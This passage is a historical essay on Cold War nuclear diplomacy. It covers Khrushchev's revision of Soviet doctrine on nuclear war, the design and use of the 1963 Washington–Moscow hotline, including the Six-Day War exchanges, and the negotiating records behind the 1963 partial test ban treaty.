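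The Central Committee made a more practical objection in its resolution, which Khrushchev read out to party members of the Supreme Soviet on 8 February. It argued that talk of the end of civilization could make people passive and so help imperialists who hoped to frighten them with "atomic blackmail". In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), Khrushchev added that the party had always taught that a war would bring the end of capitalism, not of civilization, and would expand Soviet borders. He said Malenkov's phrase demobilized people. Much of this concerns the effect of saying that war would end civilization, rather than whether it would.

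Malenkov told the same meeting that his public resignation statement would not give all the reasons in the resolution, because the international situation had to be considered. In the statement he then read out, he blamed his lack of experience in local work and the poor state of agriculture, and did not mention Germany, Beria or nuclear war. In the published version, *Malenkov Resigns* (Malenkov, 1955), he warned that "bourgeois hysterical viragos" would invent slanders about his departure.

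### Khrushchev changes the doctrine

Less than six months later the Soviet leaders met Eisenhower at Geneva. With only a Soviet interpreter present, Eisenhower told the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded within a month. Zhukov replied that if each side dropped 300 or 400 bombs in the first days of a war, one could imagine what would become of the atmosphere. Smirnov and Zubok are sure that Zhukov spoke with Khrushchev's consent. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that Geneva had convinced the Soviet leaders that their enemies feared them as much as they feared their enemies.

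Khrushchev changed the doctrine at the party's Twentieth Congress in February 1956. He told the delegates that Lenin's thesis that war was inevitable under imperialism had been right when imperialism covered the whole world and the opponents of war were weak. He said there was now a strong socialist camp, a large group of uncommitted states, a bigger labour movement and an organised peace movement. Capitalism still gave rise to wars, but war was "not fatalistically inevitable". Stalin had rebuked party members for making a similar argument four years earlier.

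Khrushchev based the change on the strength of socialism. He mentioned the bomb's destructiveness mainly to score a point against Western leaders, who, he noted, now admitted that an atomic war would have no victor but did not yet dare to say that capitalism would "find its grave" in one. The claim that socialism would win such a war had survived the congress. Khrushchev therefore did not admit in the 1956 report that nuclear war would spare no one, though he did include the warning about "only two ways" that he repeated in *Foreign Affairs* in 1959.

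### What coexistence left out

Khrushchev insisted that peaceful coexistence was a principle, not a tactic. He offered friendship with the United States, an end to hydrogen bomb tests before any general disarmament, and a contest that he said communism would win because it produced more. Time magazine summed up the new policy as "coexist capitalism to death". Khrushchev also accepted that some countries might reach socialism through parliament, without civil war.

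The policy of coexistence still allowed Soviet leaders to threaten other countries. In November 1956, nine months after the congress, Moscow warned Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach their countries while the two were fighting in Egypt over the Suez Canal. The following June, Mikoyan boasted to the Central Committee that the warning had "decided the fate of Egypt". He was also pleased that the Soviet Union had been strong enough to keep its troops in Hungary after putting down the uprising there.

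At that 1957 meeting Molotov attacked Khrushchev for telling *The New York Times* that international tension came down to relations between the two superpowers. Molotov wanted to exploit every split among the capitalist countries to weaken the United States. Mikoyan answered that the question of war now depended on the biggest powers of the two camps, those with the hydrogen bomb. The argument over strategy also decided who would rule, and Molotov lost.

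The leadership then began to publish warnings of the kind it had suppressed in 1954. At Kurchatov's suggestion, the physicist Andrei Sakharov calculated the harm from nuclear tests and estimated that each megaton might eventually kill as many as 10,000 people over several thousand years. Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in March 1958 and approved the resulting articles that June, and Soviet magazines distributed abroad carried a popular version. Yet in October 1961 he had a 50-megaton bomb tested over the Arctic, which by Sakharov's estimate could kill up to half a million people. Smirnov, who had helped to develop the bomb, later wrote with a colleague that it never had any military significance and that its main purpose was intimidation.

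### The open letter of July 1963

Soviet leaders stated the case against nuclear war most fully when they had to defend it against other communists. By 1963 the Chinese party was accusing them of abandoning revolution and surrendering to the United States over Cuba. The Soviet Communist Party (CPSU) replied in an open letter (CPSU Central Committee, 1963), which its newspaper *Pravda* published on 14 July, while delegates of the two parties were meeting in Moscow.

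The Soviet letter's best-known line is that "the atomic bomb does not draw class distinctions" but destroys everybody within range. Under the old Marxist doctrine, war would destroy only the ruling class. The letter argued that a bomb would kill millions of workers for every monopolist, because capitalists are a small group living mostly among workers and peasants. It added that workers in capitalist countries had not asked anyone to liberate them this way, and that if a war killed exploiters and exploited together, nobody would remain to build the "beautiful future" that Chinese writers expected to rise from the ruins.

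This also answers Molotov's argument of 1955 that the end of civilization was impossible because it contradicted Marxism. The Central Committee now held that Marxism required communists to prevent nuclear war, since the class they claimed to represent would die in it. It also dropped the complaint against Malenkov in its 1955 resolution, that the truth about nuclear war would paralyse the masses. When the Chinese raised a similar objection, the Soviet party replied that the truth would mobilize them.

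The letter's reasoning about trusting the enemy resembles the theory of repeated play. The Chinese held that imperialists would always cheat. The Central Committee replied that eight months after the missile crisis, the United States had kept its promise not to invade Cuba and the Soviet Union had removed its missiles. It described trust as a matter of "sober calculation", not belief.

The Central Committee limited coexistence to relations between governments. It did not extend the idea to relations between classes, to ideology or to colonial peoples fighting for independence. It defended wars of liberation as unavoidable and listed Vietnam, Algeria and Cuba among the countries it had helped. It said the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first but would not hesitate to use them if attacked. If "imperialist madmen" did start a war, it warned, the peoples would sweep capitalism away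 and bury it. The Committee thus kept the old promise of victory as a warning to the enemy, while also arguing that nobody would be left to enjoy it.

Clemens (1965), in *Moscow and Arms Control*, cautions that both sides distorted each other's views in this quarrel, citing the alleged Chinese indifference to nuclear war as an example. The letter, to which the Chinese had their own reply, is therefore poor evidence of what Mao thought. It is better evidence of the position Khrushchev was willing to defend before communists everywhere, even though doing so did some damage to the unity of the movement he led.

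### Conviction, ambition or delay

Khrushchev attacked Malenkov at least partly to win the struggle to succeed Stalin. He condemned Malenkov's idea in January 1955 and had apparently accepted it by July, when Malenkov no longer stood in his way. Siegelbaum's *Hydrogen Bomb* notes that Malenkov's return to the standard line did not save his career, which suggests that his rivals wanted more than a correction. But ambition explains Khrushchev's reversal less well, because he had won by defending the orthodox position and could have kept it. He later used coexistence against Molotov, but he still held to it after defeating his rivals in 1957, and it led to an open quarrel with China in 1963.

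A policy of buying time would also fit much of the record. In June 1957 Molotov still spoke of the "postponement" of war as well as its prevention, and the Suez threats and the 50-megaton test show that Khrushchev exploited his weapons as he got more of them. However, wanting to delay war is compatible with wanting to survive. A leader who believes that history is moving toward his side's victory has good reason to be patient and strong reason to avoid war, the one event that could prevent that victory. Confidence in communism made Khrushchev more willing to wait, provided he had stopped expecting to win such a war.

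Smirnov and Zubok favour conviction as the explanation, and they say the weapons designers, above all Kurchatov, played a critical part in educating the leadership. Smirnov was a weapons designer himself and worked at the institute named after Kurchatov, so he may overstate his profession's influence. The stronger evidence is that Khrushchev received the physicists' warning, that Zhukov privately repeated something very like it within sixteen months, and that the party later published similar warnings. Clemens gives the physicists no such role. He thinks Soviet arms control policy depended mainly on the military balance and Khrushchev's judgement that he could deal with moderate Western governments. Smirnov and Zubok concede that for years the fear of falling behind outweighed the fear of war, and that only the Cuban crisis sobered both sides.

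In closed meetings in 1955, Khrushchev told party colleagues that war would end capitalism but not civilization. These remarks count less heavily against a survival interest than private statements usually would, because he needed his colleagues' support and had every reason to sound orthodox. The speeches show what a Soviet leader could safely say and use against a rival, and the physicists' draft shows what the leaders had been told. Neither shows what Khrushchev privately expected a war to do. The minutes of the April 1954 meeting, where Malenkov's colleagues first reacted to his speech, were still closed when Smirnov and Zubok wrote.

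The views a Soviet leader could safely express affected which agreements he could sign. In 1955 the party listed his remark about the end of civilization among its reasons for dismissing its head of government. By July 1963 the Central Committee had told every party member that the bomb killed workers and capitalists alike, so Khrushchev could sign a treaty with Kennedy without violating party doctrine. He still had to present the treaty as a move in the class struggle, a link that Gorbachev would loosen a generation later.

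## The 1963 hotline: its text and its use

The hotline memorandum of 20 June 1963 was the first bilateral arms control agreement between the superpowers. Both governments had proposed better communications before the Cuban missile crisis, but they agreed on a direct line only after it.

### From surprise attack to a direct line

In 1954 the Soviet Union became the first country to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, which reproduces the official American history. Experts from both sides discussed the problem at Geneva in 1958 but broke off without a conclusive result. Schelling suggested a direct line that year. In 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev that ended "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" American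 soldiers and diplomats reportedly disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians behind their backs, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) on the specialist blog Electrospaces. A presidential task force recommended a hotline in 1961, but neither the military nor the State Department approved, according to Parks's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* (2023).

In April 1962 the Americans submitted a draft treaty on general disarmament to an eighteen-nation committee at Geneva. It included a clause on "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government. In July the Soviet Union added a similar clause to its own draft, but would not separate it from the rest of its programme. Both governments therefore wanted better communications three months before the crisis but still had no line.

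On 12 December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans gave the committee a paper on accidental war whose proposals governments could adopt one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the direct line on 5 April 1963. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020), relying on the memoir of the official who drafted the American delegation's instructions, reports that this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the crisis. The timing supports their explanation. The line cost no less in April 1963 than in July 1962, but Soviet leaders had since been through the crisis, and they dropped their condition that the line come with general disarmament. If shared peril leads to agreements, we would expect such a change after a frightening crisis. The American position had changed too, since the United States offered the line on its own only after the crisis.

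### Messages during the missile crisis

In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev had to write to each other through embassies and ordinary telegraph channels. Khrushchev's first settlement offer was about 3,000 words long, and Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it, according to Electrospaces. By the time the White House had finished drafting a reply, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which of the two contradictory letters expressed Soviet intentions. Pressed for time, both leaders ended up communicating through the news media.

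The 12-hour figure is second-hand, but Miller also describes delays of many hours. The first hotline machines could print 66 words a minute and would have delivered the same letter in about 45 minutes. With a faster line, Kennedy could have asked Khrushchev why he had hardened his terms.

### How the link worked

The designers chose text partly because a leader on a telephone has to answer at once, through a hurried interpreter, and may say something he would have cut from a draft. They also chose it because engineers in the 1960s could hardly make voice encryption strong enough for heads of government. The better methods of the 1970s were national secrets that neither side would share.

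The main circuit was a cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier, in Morocco, carried the operators' messages to each other and took over the leaders' messages if the cable failed. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. Without the radio circuit, such an accident during a crisis could have looked like deliberate silence.

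Under the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government gave the other four sets of its own teleprinters, with a year's spare parts, free of charge. This let Moscow send in Russian and Washington in English. The receiving side translated each message, so its own experts could check the exact words. On 10 June 1967, a Soviet message threatened action "including military". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in the White House and checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military".

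Both sides enciphered their messages with one-time tapes. The sending machine combined each character with a random one from a punched tape, the receiving machine reversed the process with an identical tape, and the operators then destroyed the tapes. An eavesdropper without the tape could not read the messages. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and had its embassy deliver them in the other's capital. The cipher machines came from a Norwegian firm that sold them commercially for about $1,000 each, so neither side had to reveal anything about its secret codes.

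Operators also tested the link every hour, Washington on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones. They sent poems, short stories and passages on nature or music, and avoided politics. On the opening day, 30 August 1963, Washington sent the typists' sentence about the quick brown fox, and Moscow replied with a description of the setting sun. The tests would reveal a fault within hours and get the operators used to working together before any crisis. They could still make mistakes. In June 1967 the American operators asked their Moscow colleagues how to address the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson's first message went out to "Comrade Kosygin", which left the Russians wondering whether he was making fun of them.

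The main American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the president had no red telephone for it. Films such as *Fail Safe* (1964) popularised the image of a president picking up a red phone. The American military did have red telephones, but for internal calls. Even Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the line ended at the White House until the first Soviet message arrived in 1967. He then ordered a connection to the White House.

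### The Six-Day War

The Americans reportedly used the link on the day of Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. The State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the first substantive message to 5 June 1967, after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Moscow backed the Arab states and Washington backed Israel, and Kosygin urged Johnson to use his influence on the Israelis. The two leaders exchanged 20 messages by 10 June. The Liberty Incident, a website that publishes declassified texts, counts nine from Moscow and eleven from Washington. The published texts deal mainly with a cease-fire, although Electrospaces describes the messages as mostly about the movements of the two fleets.

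Three of the messages concerned the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June and that Israel said it had hit in error. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft flying towards the ship, and so towards the Egyptian coast, were there only to investigate. Kosygin answered within an hour that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. Thompson, in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, called this the right way to use the line and thought it had impressed the Russians. It is a good example, but weaker than it looks, because an official had telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same news an hour before Johnson's message went out, according to American documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. The message reached Moscow at 11:24 a.m. Washington time, and the Navy had recalled the aircraft by 11:25.

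The most dangerous exchange came two days later, when Israeli forces were advancing in Syria. Kosygin wrote that unless the fighting stopped within hours, Moscow would take an "independent decision", and that this "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the operators' times for that morning, in Washington time.

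| Sender | Johnson approved | Sent | Received | Johnson had the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosygin | – | 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:05 |
| Johnson | 9:30 | 9:39 | no time given | – |
| Kosygin | – | 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:05 |
| Johnson | 10:50 | 10:58 | no time given | – |
| Kosygin | – | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:43 |
| Johnson | 11:54 | 11:58 | 11:59 | – |

The two sides exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, about a quarter of the time one letter had taken in 1962. Transmission took eight minutes at most. The Americans spent the rest of the time translating and deciding what to write, as the designers had intended.

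In Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* (1968), the CIA director, Richard Helms, recalled that people in the room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting. McNamara later remembered Kosygin's message as "if you want war, you will get war", which is blunter than the text. Johnson sent a calm reply over the hotline to reassure Moscow. On McNamara's suggestion, he also turned the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean as a warning, which his reply did not mention. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the move at once.

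The two sides also disagreed on the facts. Johnson relayed an Israeli assurance that the firing had stopped, but Kosygin, who had an open line to Damascus, replied that it had not. An American official warned the Israeli ambassador that American credibility with the Russians would suffer if the report was wrong. Tension fell when televised proceedings at the United Nations showed that Israel had accepted cease-fire arrangements. Miller adds that by then the Israelis had taken the Golan Heights and were ready to stop. Quick messages may have helped both leaders wait, but the Israeli halt removed the reason for a clash.

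The hotline could also carry messages faster than governments could act on them. On 6 June Johnson proposed a cease-fire with a withdrawal of forces, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. Meanwhile his ambassador at the United Nations agreed to a cease-fire without withdrawal, which Kosygin did not want. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted a cease-fire with withdrawal.

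### Threats, silence and later wars

Nixon used the line again in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, but the official history gives neither the number of messages nor their contents. The Arms Control Association notes that governments have never published a full list of uses. The available evidence is therefore weighted towards 1967, the only crisis whose messages are public.

Leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, as he wrote in his memoirs. President Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. He also once used it to send Leonid Brezhnev a more personal note, which the Russians considered an improper use of an emergency channel.

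The times when neither side used the hotline are harder to interpret. Neither wrote in the tense weeks before the 1967 war. According to Miller, Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* takes this as a sign that Moscow was not trying to calm the crisis. But Washington did not write either. Electrospaces lists two later cases in which the line apparently stayed idle: the false alarm of 9 November 1979, when American warning systems appeared to show a full Soviet missile attack, and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that reportedly made Soviet officials fear a real attack. Both were close to the accidents and misreadings described in the American paper of December 1962. Governments may stay silent in such cases because they don't want to ask a suspected attacker about an attack, or because they suspect a false alarm and fear that a message will alarm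 the other side.

### The upgrades and the accidents agreement

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, which their delegations had negotiated alongside the talks on limiting long-range nuclear forces. The same day they agreed to add two satellite circuits to the hotline, one American and one Soviet. These came into service in January 1978, when the operators closed the radio circuit and kept the cable as a reserve.

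In the accidents agreement, each government promised to guard its weapons against accidental or unauthorised use. Each also promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and to give notice of missile tests that would go beyond its borders in the other's direction. Urgent notices would go over the hotline. The agreement went further than the 1963 memorandum, which only required the two sides to keep the line working. But neither government could easily prove that the other had hidden an accident, so the agreement relied on each side's wish to avoid mistaken retaliation.

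In May 1983, Reagan proposed adding fax machines to the hotline. Talks opened in Moscow that August and continued in Washington in January 1984, two months after Able Archer, and the two sides signed an agreement in July. From 1986, leaders could send maps, charts and handwritten letters. The talks continued through one of the worst periods of the rivalry, which is good evidence that both governments valued the line for its own sake.

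Schelling had also wanted a line for limiting or stopping a war that had already begun, but neither government built one sturdy enough for that. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and Desmond Ball, a strategic analyst, reached a similar conclusion in 1991.

### Why this agreement was easy, and what it proves

The hotline had almost none of the features that make arms control hard. It did not change the balance of military strength, it needed only two governments, and it gave neither a reason to cheat. It also needed no inspectors, because the hourly tests would reveal a neglected terminal. Each government paid for its own end of the cable, and they shared the cost of the stretch between London and Helsinki.

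Such an agreement arguably proves little about trust, because it was designed so that neither side needed any. Each side made its own tapes, translated the other's words itself and could break off at will. The memorandum does not require honest messages, and a leader planning an attack could use the line to lull the other. Chatham House researchers, whom Miller quotes, argued that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to have an interest in resolving the crisis. But that trust is narrow and amounts to believing that the other leader also wants to live. The messages of 1967 were most convincing where the reader could check them. The Soviet navy could watch the American fleet, and Kosygin could ask Damascus whether the firing had stopped.

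The text of the memorandum is poor evidence of motive. It opens with the words "For use in time of emergency" and gives no other reason for the line. The negotiating dates are better evidence, because Moscow dropped its condition only after the Cuban missile crisis. But Soviet leaders lost little by dropping it, and they gave up no weapon or test for the sake of the line. The operators' log records the minute each message arrived and its wording, but we cannot tell from it what either leader would have done without the line. Kosygin and Johnson both praised the line afterwards, but Simon and Simon caution that it is unclear whether their praise was justified.

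## The 1963 test ban: motives in the negotiating records

The test ban is better evidence of motive than the hotline agreement, which the two governments signed eleven weeks after Moscow accepted the idea and which required neither to give up anything it valued. The test ban took almost five years of talks and ended a kind of testing that generals and weapons designers on both sides wanted to continue. American officials also recorded their discussions with each other at nearly every stage.

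### The experts' report and the moratorium

Early in 1958 the Soviet government called for a joint halt to nuclear tests, and on 31 March it announced that it was stopping its own. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did not immediately stop their own tests, but they persuaded Khrushchev to send scientists to Geneva to discuss how to police a ban.

This Conference of Experts compared four ways of detecting an explosion: sampling the air for debris, and recording sound waves, seismic waves and radio pulses. An explosion deep underground gives off little except seismic waves, which can look like those of a small earthquake. The experts concluded that 170 control posts would detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But as Burr and Montford point out, the experts' report did not settle who would staff the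 posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection.

On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Lewis Strauss, who had recently left the chairmanship of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made American nuclear weapons, told him this was a triumph for the Russians. Eisenhower replied that the commission's position offered "no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". The quotation comes from Strauss's own note of the meeting, and Strauss opposed the halt, so he had no reason to make the president look good.

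All three countries hurried through more tests that autumn, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. The moratorium held for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. Either side could resume as soon as it saw the other testing, and in a repeated game that threat should sustain restraint. But the threat depended on detection, and in April 1961 the CIA director, Allen Dulles, told Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American instruments picked up a small secret test.

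On 31 August 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it was ending the moratorium, and it exploded the first bomb the next day. A test series takes months to prepare, so the Soviet military was presumably getting ready while the diplomats were still talking. A week later the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev complained to an American colleague that the United States had tested more than a hundred weapons and his own country only 70. His complaint fits what we would expect, since a state that is behind has reason to reject an agreement that keeps it there. After the third Soviet test Kennedy ordered underground tests, and he later told his ambassador to the United Nations that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times". The United States resumed testing in the atmosphere in April 1962. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) counts 178 tests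 by the four nuclear powers that year, a record.

### Twenty inspections or three

The Geneva talks stalled over underground tests. The Americans and British insisted that inspectors visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, and the Soviets suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

A mistaken American estimate made the dispute worse. In December 1958 Air Force analysts concluded from new test data that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and estimated that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than previously thought. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, feared that Moscow would see the change of position as "a breach of faith". The earthquake estimate was far too high, as Soviet scientists said at the time, but the analysts' work was so secret that nobody corrected the error for years.

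Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research organisation RAND, then described how a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, which would make it shake the surrounding rock much less. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that a 100-kiloton test might in theory look like a half-kiloton one. To have a real chance of catching small tests, the United States would have to inspect every tremor of that size in the Soviet Union, about 1,715 a year. But even a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of roughly a million cubic metres, which one State Department adviser thought almost impossible to dig. Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", according to his acting secretary of state, and did not demand certainty.

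| Date | American and British position (inspections a year) | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none by the end of the year |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy would have settled for 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections still preferred, but not for a partial ban | None |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, a government that tested secretly n times would have a (1 − p)^n chance of escaping discovery, where p is the share of tremors inspected. With ten secret tests a year, inspectors would find at least one 89% of the time if they made 20 visits, 65% with ten, 40% with five and 26% with three. Good intelligence would improve these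 odds by pointing inspectors to the right tremor. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought that even a visit to the right place had a very small chance of success.

By 1962 an American research programme, Project VELA, had found that Soviet territory had fewer tremors that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than earlier estimates suggested, and Washington reduced the number of inspections it demanded. That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three. He claimed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four, which Dean denied. Kennedy privately authorised his officials to settle for five, but the Soviets would not go above three.

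James Goodby worked on the test ban at the State Department. In interviews published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections, he says most of his colleagues thought the Senate would reject a treaty with only three inspections. They hoped to persuade senators to accept a low number by showing that each inspection would be thorough, but the Soviets refused to discuss what inspectors could do until the Americans agreed to three.

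Khrushchev's suspicion of inspectors had some basis. Eisenhower had said in 1959 that it was important to place "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union, and in late 1962 the Soviet security service caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had been giving Western intelligence important information on Soviet strategic forces. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador, speaking of inspections, that he "would add not a single one". A comprehensive ban, which would have included underground tests, failed because, as McDonnell pointed out, inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also have revealed how weak the Soviet Union was.

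### From the speech to the treaty

Macmillan kept pressing Kennedy to try again. Goodby recalls that when he wanted the president to hear an idea, he gave it to the British embassy, which passed it to Macmillan, who passed it to Kennedy. On 10 June 1963, at American University in Washington, Kennedy announced that the three governments would hold talks in Moscow and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Norman Cousins, an editor who had met Khrushchev privately, contributed some of the speech's language. According to the State Department, Khrushchev later called the speech the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt".

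In East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which would need no inspectors. He linked the offer rather vaguely to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963), Washington gave the partial ban much more serious attention only after this speech.

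Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham met Khrushchev in the Kremlin on 15 July. *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, the American record Harriman sent, describes more than three hours of jokes, offers and boasts about fertiliser. Khrushchev said at the start that he would no longer accept any inspections, withdrawing his earlier offer of two or three. When Harriman assured him that the inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Neither side argued for long, since both were ready to sign the partial ban.

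The negotiators agreed on the text in ten days. The Americans brought a draft that they and the British had offered in August 1962, without success. The Soviet draft mentioned France, the fourth nuclear power, but Khrushchev agreed to remove the reference because France was not taking part in the talks. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had talked of digging a new Panama Canal with nuclear devices, wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, but the negotiators dropped that too.

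The negotiators argued longer over withdrawal. Harriman wanted the treaty to let a party leave if another country's nuclear explosions endangered it, because the Senate would worry about Chinese tests. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to mention explosions, possibly because that might suggest Washington was pressing Moscow to act against China. They settled on "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty, which could hardly mean anything but nuclear explosions. Khrushchev did not insist on his proposed non-aggression pact, and the three governments mentioned it only in their communiqué.

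### Fear of war

Many accounts begin with the missile crisis. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), for example, the crisis deeply shook leaders on both sides and gave the first impetus to real nuclear arms control. The timing fits, since Moscow rejected the partial ban two months before the crisis and accepted it nine months afterwards. But during the same period Khrushchev's quarrel with China came into the open and both superpowers completed large series of tests, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether the crisis, the quarrel or the tests changed his mind.

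Khrushchev told Harriman that in a nuclear war "both robbers and those robbed" would perish, and that war or peace affected everybody regardless of class. *Pravda* had printed the same argument against the Chinese the day before. But Khrushchev also told his visitors that under the test ban the arms race would go on and war would still be possible. He said the ban would only satisfy the public that nobody was contaminating the air any more. To prevent war, he suggested other measures, including the non-aggression pact and control posts at railway junctions, ports and airfields to give warning of a surprise attack. When Harriman asked if missile bases would be open to inspection, Khrushchev said no.

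The Americans had a more specific reason to connect testing with war, which was the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy said in March 1963 that by the 1970s the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers, which he called "the greatest possible danger and hazard". In April McNamara told other senior officials that the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one. His remark is evidence of a survival motive expressed in private, but he was arguing for a comprehensive ban. A partial ban would hinder new nuclear states much less, because a country could still develop a weapon by testing underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that a partial ban would stop anyone, but thought it "worth a try".

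### Fallout and public opinion

The treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout and allowed the rest, so concern about fallout explains its terms better than fear of war does. But that concern was partly about war. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* describes the tests of the 1950s as both a threat to health and a constant reminder of what nuclear war would do.

In private, officials talked about public opinion more than about illness. John Foster Dulles asked his advisers in April 1958 if better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". In 1961 Kennedy put off resuming tests, largely because of world opinion, until the Soviets tested first. In April 1962, after approving new atmospheric tests, he worried that people could photograph the mushroom cloud from a Nevada test, and wanted that test held at the end of the series. Khrushchev told Harriman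 in Moscow that a ban in three environments would meet the demands of world opinion.

Public opinion could not stop either government from testing when it badly wanted to, as the 178 explosions of 1962 show. It did make testing politically harder, and the partial ban removed that difficulty without ending the tests. Kimball and Boese observe that the public pressed less for a comprehensive ban once the visible explosions had stopped.

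### China and France

Three days after the Kremlin meeting, Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* gave Washington his theory that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign, to isolate China in the eyes of the poorer nations whose support both communist powers sought. His evidence was a conversation with Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, who hoped that "all 130 countries" would join and that African countries in particular would then put pressure on Beijing. Harriman called the theory "still too nebulous to accept".

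Other evidence supports him. At a reception in Moscow, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would let Moscow call Beijing to account after China's first nuclear test. Kennedy read the report of her remark, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. In October, Gromyko himself agreed with Kennedy that the treaty would make China's political situation more difficult.

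The Americans wanted to do more than isolate China. Kennedy and his advisers considered military action against the Chinese nuclear programme, possibly together with the Soviet Union, and Kennedy told Harriman to find out if Moscow might be interested. In the Kremlin, Harriman asked what would happen when China exploded its bomb. Khrushchev answered that exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, and that only the two superpowers had been able to accumulate them. He later said that the Chinese would be "more restrained" once they had such weapons. Whatever he thought privately, Khrushchev would not plan an attack on another communist state with an American, and Harriman got no further.

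Kennedy tried to persuade France by offering to explore alternatives that might make its atmospheric tests unnecessary. President Charles de Gaulle refused because he expected any such help to come with conditions on how France could use its weapons.

If the superpowers were protecting their joint dominance, as Cameron argues, they should have lost interest if the states they feared stayed out. Yet both signed knowing that China, and probably France, would not join. This is evidence against the idea that the ban was mainly meant to stop the Chinese bomb, but not against Harriman's theory, because the treaty would isolate China more if China refused to sign than if it joined.

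### West Germany

Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb at least as much as a Chinese one. They also disliked an American plan for a multilateral force, a NATO nuclear missile fleet in which West Germany would take part. *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente* (Wenger and Suri, 2000) traces Khrushchev's threats over Berlin and Cuba partly to fear of a nuclear-armed West German army.

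In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg treats the test ban as part of a set of understandings that settled the Cold War in Europe, under which West Germany would stay non-nuclear, American troops would remain there, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. West Germany signed the treaty, and the arrangement he describes lasted.

The negotiating record offers less support for Trachtenberg's interpretation. Kennedy gave Harriman considerable freedom to use the multilateral force as a bargaining chip, but on 18 July Harriman proposed to say as little as possible about the spread of nuclear weapons, because the Soviets would raise the multilateral force and he would have to retreat. Khrushchev told Harriman he was not raising the German peace treaty in these talks. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained bitterly that nobody had consulted him,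 but he spoke to McNamara about recognition of East Germany, not about weapons. An unspoken understanding would leave few traces, so these records do not refute Trachtenberg. They suggest that the test ban made a settlement easier without being part of an agreed bargain.

### The American lead and the cost of arms

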